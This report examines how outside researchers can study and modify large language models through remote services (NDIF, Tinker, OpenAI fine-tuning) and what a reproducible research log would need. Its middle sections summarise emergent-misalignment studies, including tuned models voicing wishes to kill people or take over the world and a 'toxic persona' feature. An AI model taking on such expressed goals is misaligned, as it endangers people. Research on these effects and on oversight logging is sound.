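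NNsight itself adds almost no time. On the cluster machine, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with three other libraries for changing a model's internals, and all four took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds to patch Llama-3.1-8B. One of them, TransformerLens, took about 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 6 for NNsight, probably because TransformerLens converts the weights into a standard form.

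In Petals, an older system, volunteers each host some of a model's layers, and a user's request passes from one volunteer's machine to the next. The user's experiment code runs on her own computer. To change an activation in layer 16, she downloads the activations at that point, edits them and sends them back so the volunteers' machines can continue.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of Petals and NDIF on one server with a single graphics processor, over a network that carried about 60 megabytes a second. The two were about equally fast at running a model. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, though they give that result only as a plot. It was faster because it makes the change on the server, while Petals sends the activations to the user and back. By a rough calculation, the activations at one layer come to about 5 megabytes for 32 prompts of 20 tokens, in a model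 that uses 4,096 numbers per token. Sending them both ways takes nearly 0.2 seconds, and the user has to do it again for every run in which she changes something. NDIF returns only 32 scores. The makers of NDIF ran this comparison on a small private set-up, but the reason for the difference would hold elsewhere.

### Which experiments work this way

Patching works well through a remote interface. In another of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' examples, the server runs two prompts side by side, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". After layer 5, it copies the activations at the end of "Colosseum" over those at the end of "Louvre", and the model completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome". The experiment takes one line of code to copy the activations and one to get the result.

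A researcher can also get gradients. She calculates a result inside the block, requests a backward pass from it and saves the gradients of any activations she wants. Attribution patching uses these gradients to estimate the effect of patching many parts of a model without patching each one. The researcher can also change gradients during the backward pass, for instance by setting one layer's to zero and doubling another's.

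To steer the model, the researcher writes a line much like the one that sets the neurons to 10, but this line adds a stored list of numbers to the activations. To train a probe on the server, she puts the training loop in a session, and the server returns only the finished classifier. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code for training a simple linear probe this way on the 405-billion-weight Llama.

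Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues claim that NNsight can express any experiment that a researcher could write with ordinary PyTorch hooks. This is plausible for operations built from PyTorch's own parts, since NNsight covers all 217 of the library's basic operations on arrays of numbers. But some kinds of work are still awkward to do this way, even when NNsight can express them.

Interactive debugging is the most obvious thing that is harder with a remote model. A researcher with her own copy can pause the model partway through a run, inspect its activations, change something and continue. With a remote model, she has to decide what to inspect before the run begins, then send a second request once she has seen the results. NNsight reduces this problem by running the experiment locally on stand-ins that have the right shapes but no values, which catches mistakes such as adding a list of 4,096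 numbers to one of 8,192. This check can't catch mistakes that depend on the values, such as steering so hard that the model produces nonsense. NDIF's *The Fabric* recommends developing a method locally on a small model, then running the same code remotely on a large one. That is sensible for an established method, but it doesn't help much when the effect a researcher is studying appears only in the large model.

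Custom kernels are also hard to use on someone else's server. These are low-level programs for a graphics processor, which researchers sometimes write to make an unusual calculation fast. They aren't among PyTorch's basic operations, so somebody would have to install them on the server. The operator of a shared service has good reason to refuse, the same reason that Garçon users couldn't share a model. A laboratory that needs its own kernels could run a private NDIF, because the code is public, but it would have to supply the hardware and maintain the service.

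Very large collections of activations are the hardest to move. To train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher might need the activations for a billion tokens. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, that is about 8 terabytes, which would take 38 hours to download at the 60 megabytes a second of the Petals test. Training the autoencoder on the server avoids the download but occupies a model that other people are waiting for, so a shared service would probably need a separate copy for such jobs.

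### The service in late 2026

NNsight has changed a good deal since Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described it. Users still write a block of code and mark what they want to keep with `.save()`. In the 2024 version, that code handled only placeholders, and a simple loop over a dataset needed NNsight's own kind of loop. The version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was 0.8.4 in November 2026. In that version, the code handles the actual values as the model reaches each component, and researchers write their changes in the order they happen.

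The new style is easier to write, because ordinary Python can react to an actual activation. It may also make shared use harder to keep safe. If the server now receives Python code instead of a list of known operations, it has to confine that code, which is closer to Garçon's problem. Anyone reviewing the request log would also find such a list easier to check than a program.

In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues listed vLLM, a popular system for serving language models quickly to many users, among those that gave only black-box access. NNsight now includes a wrapper for vLLM and another for models that generate images. This weakens the argument that researchers can look inside a model only if it runs on slow, special-purpose research software. The package also comes with instructions for AI coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so some of the requests a server receives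 may come from programs written by AI agents.

All the models NDIF hosts are open. According to its *Get Started* page, they include Llama 3.1 models of several sizes and DeepSeek-R1 models, and anyone who registers for a key can use them for free. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists GPT-J-6B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. The largest named model, Llama 3.1 405B, dates from 2024, so whether researchers can study the newest open models there depends on how easily NDIF can add them.

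In September 2025, NDIF (2025) invited researchers to pilot "hot-swapping", in which the service loads a model when someone asks for it, and said a later release would let users run any model from Hugging Face. It now offers to load models on demand, including snapshots from partway through training. Researchers can use these snapshots to see when a behaviour appeared without retraining the model, but only if the model's developers published them.

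Loading models on demand makes NDIF slower to start, however. Start-up was nearly instant in the benchmarks because the model was already in memory. A model that few people use has to load first, which took more than 40 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter Llama on a cluster.

Anyone can install NNsight and run it on their own hardware, but only researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use NDIF's publicly funded computers. They identify themselves through a university login system, so the operator can connect each request to a person.

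Other people have started building on NDIF. lmprobe is a library that automatically trains probes from two contrasting sets of prompts supplied by the user. Its *Remote Execution* page explains how to run it on NDIF with a single setting, but warns that the developers haven't fully tested this option. In October 2025, NDIF opened a public test of Workbench, a website for exploring the inside of a 405-billion-weight model, which NDIF (2025) advertised as needing no code. *NDIF*, a conference abstract for neuroscientists, proposes experimenting on large language models in place of experiments that nobody can yet do on a whole brain, such as recording all of its activity in detail or disturbing chosen parts of it.

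### Closed models

No service described here gives outside researchers the same access to a closed model. According to NDIF, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users send inputs and receive outputs but not observe or change the calculations in between. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to such models a key limitation of their work. They urge companies to adopt their approach, arguing that the weights could stay secret.

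The engineering seems possible. Garçon gave Anthropic's own researchers remote access to the internals of large models, and NDIF has shown that outside researchers can share a model without downloading it. But an open model is an easy test, because anyone can already get the weights and reading them through NDIF harms nobody.

Several of NDIF's safeguards therefore do less than a company would need. Running experiments on a copy of the weights protects the shared model from damage, but it doesn't by itself stop a user from reading the copy. A company would have to check or limit what `.save()` returns. The "meta" version is also a problem because NNsight gives every user the shape of every component of the model before the experiment begins. Those shapes are a fairly complete description of the architecture, which Anthropic kept even from the METR evaluators it let inside the company. A company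 could hide the shapes, but researchers would then lose the local check that catches mistakes before a request is sent, and would have to write experiments without knowing how many layers the model has.

The open weights also limit what NDIF can show about accountability. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a position paper on the service, criticises closed models for concentrating power and knowledge in a few companies, and open models for leaving nobody accountable for the damage they do. It presents NDIF as a middle way, because researchers can change how a hosted model runs without holding a copy of it. But a log can be complete only if nobody can run the model anywhere else, and anyone who wants to avoid NDIF's records can download the weights of the models it hosts today and work at home.

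## Can training and weight edits be done through an interface?

NDIF's users can change a model's activations for the length of one request, but the weights stay the same. Alignment researchers often need lasting changes, for instance to build a model organism.

A provider could offer lasting changes in three ways, which differ in how much the researcher decides and how much the provider finds out.

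| What the researcher does | What she chooses | What the provider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads a dataset and gets the use of a tuned model | The base model, the examples, a few settings | Every example, and everything she asks the tuned model | From her: the weights, the activations and most of the training method |
| Directs the training loop from her own computer | Also the loss function, the order of the data, when to save or stop | The text she trains on, a number for each token, the replies she samples | From the provider: her loss function and any rule for scoring replies |
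| Edits weights that she names | The matrix and the change she wants | The request and the exact change | From her, if the provider wishes: the old and new values |

A good test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Researchers have studied it through a company's publicly available service, inside that company, and on open models.

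### Uploading a dataset

A researcher can fine-tune a model through OpenAI's service without receiving its weights. She names a base model and supplies a file of example conversations. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the service then makes a new model from them and gives her its name. She can then send the new model prompts.

Betley and colleagues used this service in 2025 to tune GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. When Betley and colleagues asked the tuned model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. A model they tuned on secure code did not.

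*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. The better estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

The upload service was enough to show that the flawed code caused the change, because Betley and colleagues controlled both datasets and could compare the two models without knowing what had happened inside either. Schreiber and Goldstein later repeated the experiment on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, where insecure code raised misalignment by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on their own broader test.

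They could also vary settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Cutting it to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment, and the model kept 97.7% of its skill at the task it was learning. They tried only one reduced rate, so another may work better.

But they couldn't watch the misalignment appear because, they write, OpenAI's service doesn't give users checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training. OpenAI's API reference does list a call that returns a job's checkpoints, so the problem may have been that the service saved too few of them to show the order of events.

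Outside researchers are now losing this route altogether, on a schedule given in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. In May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and in July from those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers can't start new jobs. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Three of the four base models that the API reference names for fine-tuning had shutdown dates in September or October 2026.

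After January, nobody will be able to repeat the GPT-4o experiment through the service it used, but someone with a copy of an open model can repeat an experiment on it as long as they have the file.

### Directing the training from a laptop

The more flexible services mostly work on open models. Thinking Machines Lab launched one of them, Tinker, privately in October 2025 (Crouse, *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*, 2025). By December 2025 anyone could sign up, and that month the company added a model with a trillion weights (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker* announcement, 2025). According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the service began with 14 models and has since added more than 20.

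The researcher writes an ordinary Python loop, which runs on her own computer and calls four functions. `forward_backward` runs the model on a batch of text and computes gradients. `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the weights. `sample` generates replies from the current model, and `save_state` stores a snapshot. She decides what goes into each batch, how large each step is, and when to stop and test. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* contrasts this with "upload your data and we train for you" services.

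She can even train on a loss function that the provider never receives. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains the trick. The server runs the model on her text and returns ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to *n* target tokens. Her computer calculates the loss *L* from these. It also calculates a slope for each token,

*g*ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂ℓᵢ,

which says how much the loss would change if that token's log-probability rose slightly. She sends back only the slopes, and the server computes the gradient of

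*g*₁ℓ₁ + … + *g*ₙℓₙ

while holding the slopes fixed. By the chain rule, this sum has the same gradient as *L* with respect to every weight in the model. Suppose her loss is the square of a single log-probability, which is currently −2. The slope is 2 × (−2), so the server receives −4, and nothing in that number reveals the squaring. The method needs one and a half times the usual computation and can take up to three times as long.

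Reinforcement learning through an interface hides more from the provider than an upload does if the researcher runs the grader on her own machine. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to produce emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model. They used one grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. If someone did the same through a service like Tinker with a grader on her own machine, the provider could see the model's answers and the score for each, but not the rule behind the scores. With enough answers, it could probably guess the rule.

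The researcher also gives up some control, since her loss can depend only on probabilities that the server returns and so cannot penalise patterns in the activations. That excludes methods such as concept-aware fine-tuning, which uses a sparse autoencoder to influence what a model learns from its training data. Schreiber and Goldstein list it among the methods that need open weights, and say its developers used it to cut emergent misalignment about tenfold on two open models.

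Tinker also trains adapters instead of updating the full set of weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation. It uses **low-rank adaptation** (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in *B*, which equals the number of rows in *A*, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. The *Tinker Backend* documentation for Trinity-RFT, a training library that can run on Tinker, lists a default rank of 32. Users can change the rank and choose whether to train the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or the output layer.

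Limiting researchers to low-rank adapters can change a scientific result. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on insecure code with adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. Broad misalignment fell with each increase in rank, almost to zero, and approached the result of full fine-tuning. Among coherent prose replies, the rate fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. A researcher who could train only low-rank adapters might therefore report a strong effect that full fine-tuning would hardly show. Two smaller models showed almost no misalignment at any rank, so the pattern may be specific to the larger one, but the researcher would still want to check whether rank affected her result.

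Fireworks AI's service accepts code written for Tinker and, like Tinker, keeps the custom loss on the user's machine. On dedicated hardware, it can train all of a model's weights.

Neither service works as a containment system for these experiments. Tinker's users can download the weights they train, and Tinker's base models and NDIF's models are all open. Thinking Machines Lab lists an audit log among its controls for customers' administrators. The log helps a company keep track of its own employees but doesn't let outsiders check what the company does.

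### When the misalignment appears

Snapshots let researchers answer the question the upload service left open. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, saving a snapshot every five steps. They tested each model with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

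Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93.3% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned, but its alignment then got sharply worse. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe snapshot had on average 93% of the skill.

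Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned its task, and that stopping earlier would usually avoid it. They counted a model as safe if they found no statistically significant difference from the model trained on secure code, but with 720 replies per snapshot they might have missed a small difference. Stopping early did not work when they fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned early, and no stopping point kept 90% of the skill without the misalignment. However, some of their test sentences are about human safety, so the training task and the test overlap in that case.

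Any interface that saves model snapshots on request could support this work. The researchers needed to choose when to save snapshots and then question each one, but they didn't need to read activations.

### Looking for the cause

Experiments run through training services show that training on insecure code makes some models malicious and roughly when this happens, but they don't explain why. Wang and colleagues could investigate the cause in GPT-4o because they had its weights, some of its pretraining data, and a helpful-only version.

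They first trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations from pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activity rose. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features to see which ones made it misaligned.

This identified the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful one, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced villainous answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The increase in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the set they examined.

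They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that fine-tuning on flawed code strengthens the nasty ones because they would write such code. Steering provides causal evidence for this, but the researchers searched only for features that became more active, so there could be other causes.

An outsider could have produced some of their other results by uploading data to GPT-4o. They mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, and they found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove almost all of the misalignment. But in the mixing experiment, the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the score on the behavioural test was still 0%, so an outsider with the upload service would have seen nothing wrong. Misaligned behaviour appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

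Wang and colleagues also found that the helpful-only GPT-4o, which had no safety training, became about as misaligned after supervised fine-tuning as the ordinary version. This counts against the idea that emergent misalignment is the undoing of safety training. No outsider could have run this comparison on GPT-4o, because OpenAI keeps the helpful-only version for internal evaluations.

Outsiders can't check the features inside GPT-4o either. They can look for similar features in other models, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports such a search in four. Fine-tuning on narrow bad data made about 17% to 35% of these models' replies misaligned, but only 7% to 27% of the autoencoder features changed. Those that grew stronger in every model included features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay, and requests to get round a model's restrictions. These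 resemble GPT-4o's features for toxic and sarcastic characters, so the explanation probably holds for more than one company's model.

Work on open models has also made the phenomenon look more fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that when models seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples, most of that quick recovery came from a difference in the length of the training replies. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between aligned and misaligned. Nobody seems to have run the same check on the 120 examples that restored GPT-4o, though it would only require uploading training data.

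The newest comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), covers eight open models and thirteen datasets. The two most recently released models were the least susceptible to misalignment, and every model became less coherent after fine-tuning, so some of what looks like misalignment may be a loss of ability. The results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, may be a poor guide to current closed models, and OpenAI is shutting down the service through which outsiders could have tested its newer ones.

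### Recording a weight edit as two short lists

Meng and colleagues' edit, which moved the Space Needle to Paris, makes the smallest lasting change discussed here. It has the form

*W′* = *W* + *uv*ᵀ,

where *u* is a list with one number for each row of the matrix and *v* is a list with one number for each column. The number in row *i* and column *j* changes by *u*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ. If *u* is (1, 2) and *v* is (3, 0, 1), the edit adds (3, 0, 1) to the first row and (6, 0, 2) to the second. Every row changes by a multiple of the same list, which is why mathematicians call it a **rank-one edit**. It has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1.

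Storing the two lists takes far less space than storing the edited matrix. A `down_proj` matrix in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns, or about 235 million numbers, which take up about 470 megabytes at 2 bytes each. The two lists hold 8,192 + 28,672 = 36,864 numbers, which take up about 74 kilobytes, or roughly 1/6,400 as much. A server could record the whole edit this way, and anyone with the original matrix could rebuild the edited one. A rank-32 adapter on the same matrix needs 32 such pairs of lists, or about 2.4 megabytes.

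Finding *u* and *v* takes more work than storing them, and nearly all of that work needs access to the model's internals. The edit needs the key *k* for "Space Needle" and the value that produces "Paris", here called *m* because *v* already has another meaning. Meng and colleagues used the following procedure.

1. To get *k*, they put 20 short random texts in front of "Space Needle" and ran the model on each. They saved the activations entering the matrix at the subject's last token and averaged them.
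2. To get *m*, they started from a trial value and improved it with gradients, in at most 20 steps. Each step made "Paris" more likely after the prompt. It also carried a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle would remain a tower. The weights stayed frozen throughout.
3. They collected 100,000 sets of activations from Wikipedia text and computed a table *C* that records which patterns commonly enter the matrix. They needed to do this only once for each layer.
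4. They calculated *v* = *C*⁻¹*k*, and then *u* = (*m* − *Wk*) / (*v*ᵀ*k*).

The last step works because multiplying the new matrix by the key gives *Wk* + *u*(*v*ᵀ*k*), which equals *m* after substituting the formula for *u*. The table *C* protects the other facts by shaping *v* so that its product with ordinary keys is small, which leaves their outputs nearly unchanged.

The researcher could send a server the subject, the prompt, the new answer and the layer number, and get back the edited model's replies. *C* should stay on the server. For the Llama matrix, it would have 28,672 rows and columns and take up about 3.3 gigabytes at 4 bytes a number, seven times the size of the matrix it helps to edit. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL in about two seconds on one graphics processor.

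They had reasons to edit instead of fine-tuning. In a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, they compared their edit with fine-tuning that limits how far each weight may move. The edit scored 96.3% on reworded versions of the new fact, and the fine-tuning scored 63.0%. On related facts that should have stayed the same, the edit scored 73.4% and the fine-tuning 61.5%, compared with 75.7% for the untouched model. But fifteen volunteers who compared samples of text judged the edited model somewhat less fluent than the original.

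Choosing which weights to change is also an experiment. Meng and colleagues changed the attention weights of one layer to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model repeated the new fact when prompted with the original wording, but still linked the tower to Paris in other contexts. Their edit to a feed-forward matrix carried over to new contexts, and the model put the tower opposite St Peter's Basilica. The difference is evidence about where the model stores such facts. A researcher using Tinker could choose between attention and feed-forward layers, but the settings in Trinity-RFT's documentation don't let her pick a single layer.

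Tinker's main functions train, sample, save and load, and none of them overwrites a specific weight matrix. People who edit weights directly still work on their own copies of small models. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, mainly uses GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, with a smaller trial on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

They could probably use larger models without waiting for a new service. For any activations *x* that enter the matrix,

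*W′x* = *Wx* + *u*(*v*ᵀ*x*),

so a researcher can leave the weights alone and add *u*(*v*ᵀ*x*) to the matrix's output. On NDIF, that means reading the input of `down_proj`, multiplying it by *v* to get one number, and adding that number times *u* to the output. The model then behaves as if she had edited it, apart from rounding. She would have to include the change in every request, so a service for lasting edits would need to store the two lists under a name and apply them whenever someone asked for that version.

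### Work that still needs a copy or a cluster

Research on pretraining can't begin with a finished model. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Tice and colleagues to prevent emergent misalignment during pretraining. They trained models on four versions of the pretraining data, and all four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

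Training interfaces don't support new architectures for a similar reason. Tinker and Fireworks AI let customers choose from a list of existing models. A researcher who thinks a different architecture would be easier to interpret has to write the code for it, train the network, and train an ordinary one for comparison. The operator would have to run her code, which brings back the problem that made Garçon's users load separate copies.

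The provider also controls the software and hardware that carry out the training. Thinking Machines Lab says it has written its own low-level programs for LoRA, updates the service without pausing anyone's training run, and has moved to newer graphics processors twice. Most users benefit from this. But a researcher studying whether small numerical differences affect a model's behaviour needs to control those details, and she may not know when they change.

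Access to earlier snapshots is the easiest of these gaps to close. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterward. They recorded these activations from both the pretrained model and the version later trained to follow instructions. NDIF already loads published snapshots of open models, and a company could similarly let researchers choose older snapshots of a closed model. It would have to store those snapshots, at about 2 terabytes each for a model with a trillion weights, and be willing to let outsiders query versions it had never prepared for release.

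## What would a complete research log contain, and what would it cost?

Nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists, so a log of research depends on the same stored snapshots as the work on emergent misalignment. It also has to hold a good deal else. Suppose a researcher uses a server to edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, and a year later a reviewer who has never met her wants to know exactly what she did. There seems to be no agreed list of fields for such a log, but these would probably be enough:

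| Field | What it would hold for the Space Needle edit | What the reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The researcher's account, and any AI agent that sent the request for her | Whom to ask |
| Time | When the run started and ended, and whether it failed | The order of events |
| Approval | The project, its stated purpose, who approved it and what they allowed | Whether she had permission |
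| Model version | The exact weights, plus any adapters or edits already in place | What she started from |
| Input | The prompt, the 20 short random texts, and the Wikipedia text used to protect other facts | What the model read |
| Code | The intervention graph or program, with the versions of the software and the type of processor | What she did to the model |
| Random seed | The number from which the software generated its random choices | Whether a second run should match |
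| Values returned | The model's replies, and the size of anything else that left the server | What she learned and took away |
| New objects | The two lists that make up the edit, the edited model's name, and who can use it | What still exists |

For the fourth field, a hash of the weights is safer than the model's name, because a company can change the weights and keep the name. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file changes.

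The approval field makes the log more useful for catching problems, because a program can check each run against its approval. It could flag a run that trains an adapter under an approval that only covers reading activations, without anyone reading the code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies grant access to their most advanced internal systems in tiers, according to need, and enforce the rules with technical monitoring and human review. Automatic approval checks could do some of that monitoring. The paper also points out that AI systems themselves may have privileged access inside a company, which is a reason to record the agent as well as the person it works for.

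The log should also record where each new object came from. If the researcher fine-tunes her edited model, the entry for the fine-tuned model should point to the entry for the edit, and so on back to a model the company trained itself. Copying a model, merging an adapter into it, or deleting it should also create an entry.

A server can log only what it receives, and services like Tinker never receive a loss function or grader that the researcher keeps on her own computer. If the server saves the gradients or scores she sends, a reviewer could repeat the training but might struggle to work out what it rewarded. To log the missing code, the operator would have to make researchers run it on the server, and they would lose some of the flexibility that makes these services attractive.

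### Storing the numbers or storing the recipe

One way to make sure a reviewer can see everything is to save every activation. Take a model with 80 layers in which each token has 8,192 values after each layer, as in Llama 3.1 70B. At 2 bytes a value, one list per layer comes to

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes per token. A million tokens, which is several long novels, would produce about 1.3 terabytes. The text itself takes up roughly 4 megabytes, so the activations need more than 300,000 times as much space.

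That still leaves out most of what the model computes. Each layer of this model also has 28,672 neurons, and logging their values would add 4.6 megabytes per token. When a researcher trains all the weights, the gradients at every step take up about 140 gigabytes, as much as the model itself.

The alternative is to store the input, the code, the seed and the model version, and repeat the run if anyone asks. Causal tracing shows how much storage this saves. For a ten-token sentence in this model, restoring one activation at a time takes 800 runs, plus one clean run and one with noise. Saving the activations from all of them would take about 10.5 gigabytes, or around 10 terabytes for the thousand or so statements that Meng and colleagues tested. The log would instead hold the sentences, a page or two of code, the seed for the noise and the model version, plus the results, which are one probability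 per run and take up about 3 megabytes for all the statements.

It is harder to decide how much of the returned values to log, because they are sometimes far bigger than the recipe. The scores NDIF returned for the four-word prompt in the three-neuron experiment would take up 1.3 megabytes at 2 bytes each. A log could save small results whole and keep only the size and a hash of large ones. But a hash is useful only if a second run gives exactly the same numbers, because a tiny rounding difference changes the hash completely.

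*DiFR* (2025) describes a method that tolerates such differences. Its purpose is to check that a company really ran the model it claims to have run. For each token, the server takes the list of activations *a* from one layer, multiplies it by a random matrix *P* that has far fewer rows than *a* has numbers, and saves the short result

*f* = *Pa*.

To check whether a rerun is faithful, a reviewer runs the model with the same *P* and compares her fingerprints with the saved ones. Small errors in her activations will change the fingerprints slightly, whereas a different model should give clearly different ones. If *P* has 64 rows, the fingerprints for a million tokens would take up 128 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the full activations of that layer.

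Rank-one edits and low-rank adapters are so small that the server might as well store them instead of repeating the work that produced them. A fully retrained copy of the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, so a company would probably keep the final version and only some of the snapshots.

### What it takes to run an experiment again

The recipe is enough to show a reviewer what the researcher did. But to recover numbers nobody saved, or to check a result she reported, the reviewer needs to rerun the recipe and get the same answer. This is called replay, and it requires the same weights, the same software, and arithmetic that gives the same results each time.

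Keeping the weights mostly takes storage and discipline. If a company deletes a base model, it can no longer replay any experiment on that model or on anything researchers made from it, since an adapter is useless without its base.

A complete log would include the software environment as well as the code. *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the team that builds a platform for medical research, cites a study of more than 2,000 sets of research files that scientists had deposited publicly. In that study, 74% of the files written in R, a statistics language, stopped with an error when run, and 56% still did after common faults such as missing libraries were fixed. *OpenSAFELY* recommends storing the whole software environment with the code, which the team's platform does by keeping old versions of its software packages available.

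The arithmetic is the least obvious problem. Computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four digits gets 1,000 when it adds 0.4 to 1,000, and still gets 1,000 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A large model does an enormous number of such additions for every token.

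Fixing the seed doesn't help with this. A model usually picks each token at random from its probabilities, and the seed makes the software repeat the same random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the probabilities themselves can still differ between runs.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces differences between runs of the same request mainly to the way servers share a model. A busy server groups requests from several people into a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its additions. A researcher's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. For a while people blamed graphics processors, which do many additions at once and might finish them in any order, but the lab ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and got identical results.

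A forum summary of the work, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that a thousand runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies with vLLM's standard settings. With new low-level programs that always add numbers in the same order, all thousand runs produced the same reply. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown from that early version at about 61.5%.

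vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving system, now have settings meant to give repeatable results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether they do. They sent the same text while varying only how the server handled it:

- which other requests shared the batch;
- whether the server read a long prompt in one piece or several;
- whether the model wrote a passage token by token or read it all at once;
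- whether the server reused calculations saved from an earlier request.

Qin and colleagues then compared raw next-token scores bit by bit. vLLM's repeatable setting passed all 784 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B but, with the same attention software, passed 209 on Gemma 3 4B. An operator would therefore have to test every model it hosts. Their own system passed every comparison on seven Llama and Gemma models, but it ran more slowly than vLLM and SGLang at their ordinary settings.

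A one-bit mismatch often doesn't matter, but it can change a model's answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only how busy the server was changed SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. They also measured how much preventing this slows down a 70-billion-weight Llama and a smaller Qwen model. The repeatable settings in vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary ones, while their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Those are the developers' figures for their own software, but they suggest that the slowdown is shrinking quickly.

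Detent is faster because it leaves most of the server's shortcuts alone. For each calculation, a server chooses among several low-level programs depending on the size of the batch. Detent finds the few values that link the batch to this choice and fixes them in advance. For one attention program on the Llama model, three values were enough. Xin and colleagues write the output as

*y* = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*),

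where *x* is the prompt, *s* is the seed, *M* is the model's code and weights, *D* is the serving software and hardware, *T* is the set of values that Detent fixes, and *B* is everything else happening on the server, including other people's requests. If changing *B* never changes *y*, a log entry needs only the other five. Otherwise, a reviewer who wanted an exact replay would have to recreate the work of everyone who was using the server at the time.

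A company serving millions of customers may not want to slow service for all of them to keep a research log. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes another system, LLM-42, which checks for differences and redoes the affected work only for requests that need to be repeatable. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs repeatability, and research would be a small share.

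These tests covered ordinary text generation but did not include the calculations that interpretability researchers insert into the model. Those calculations also have to add numbers in a fixed order.

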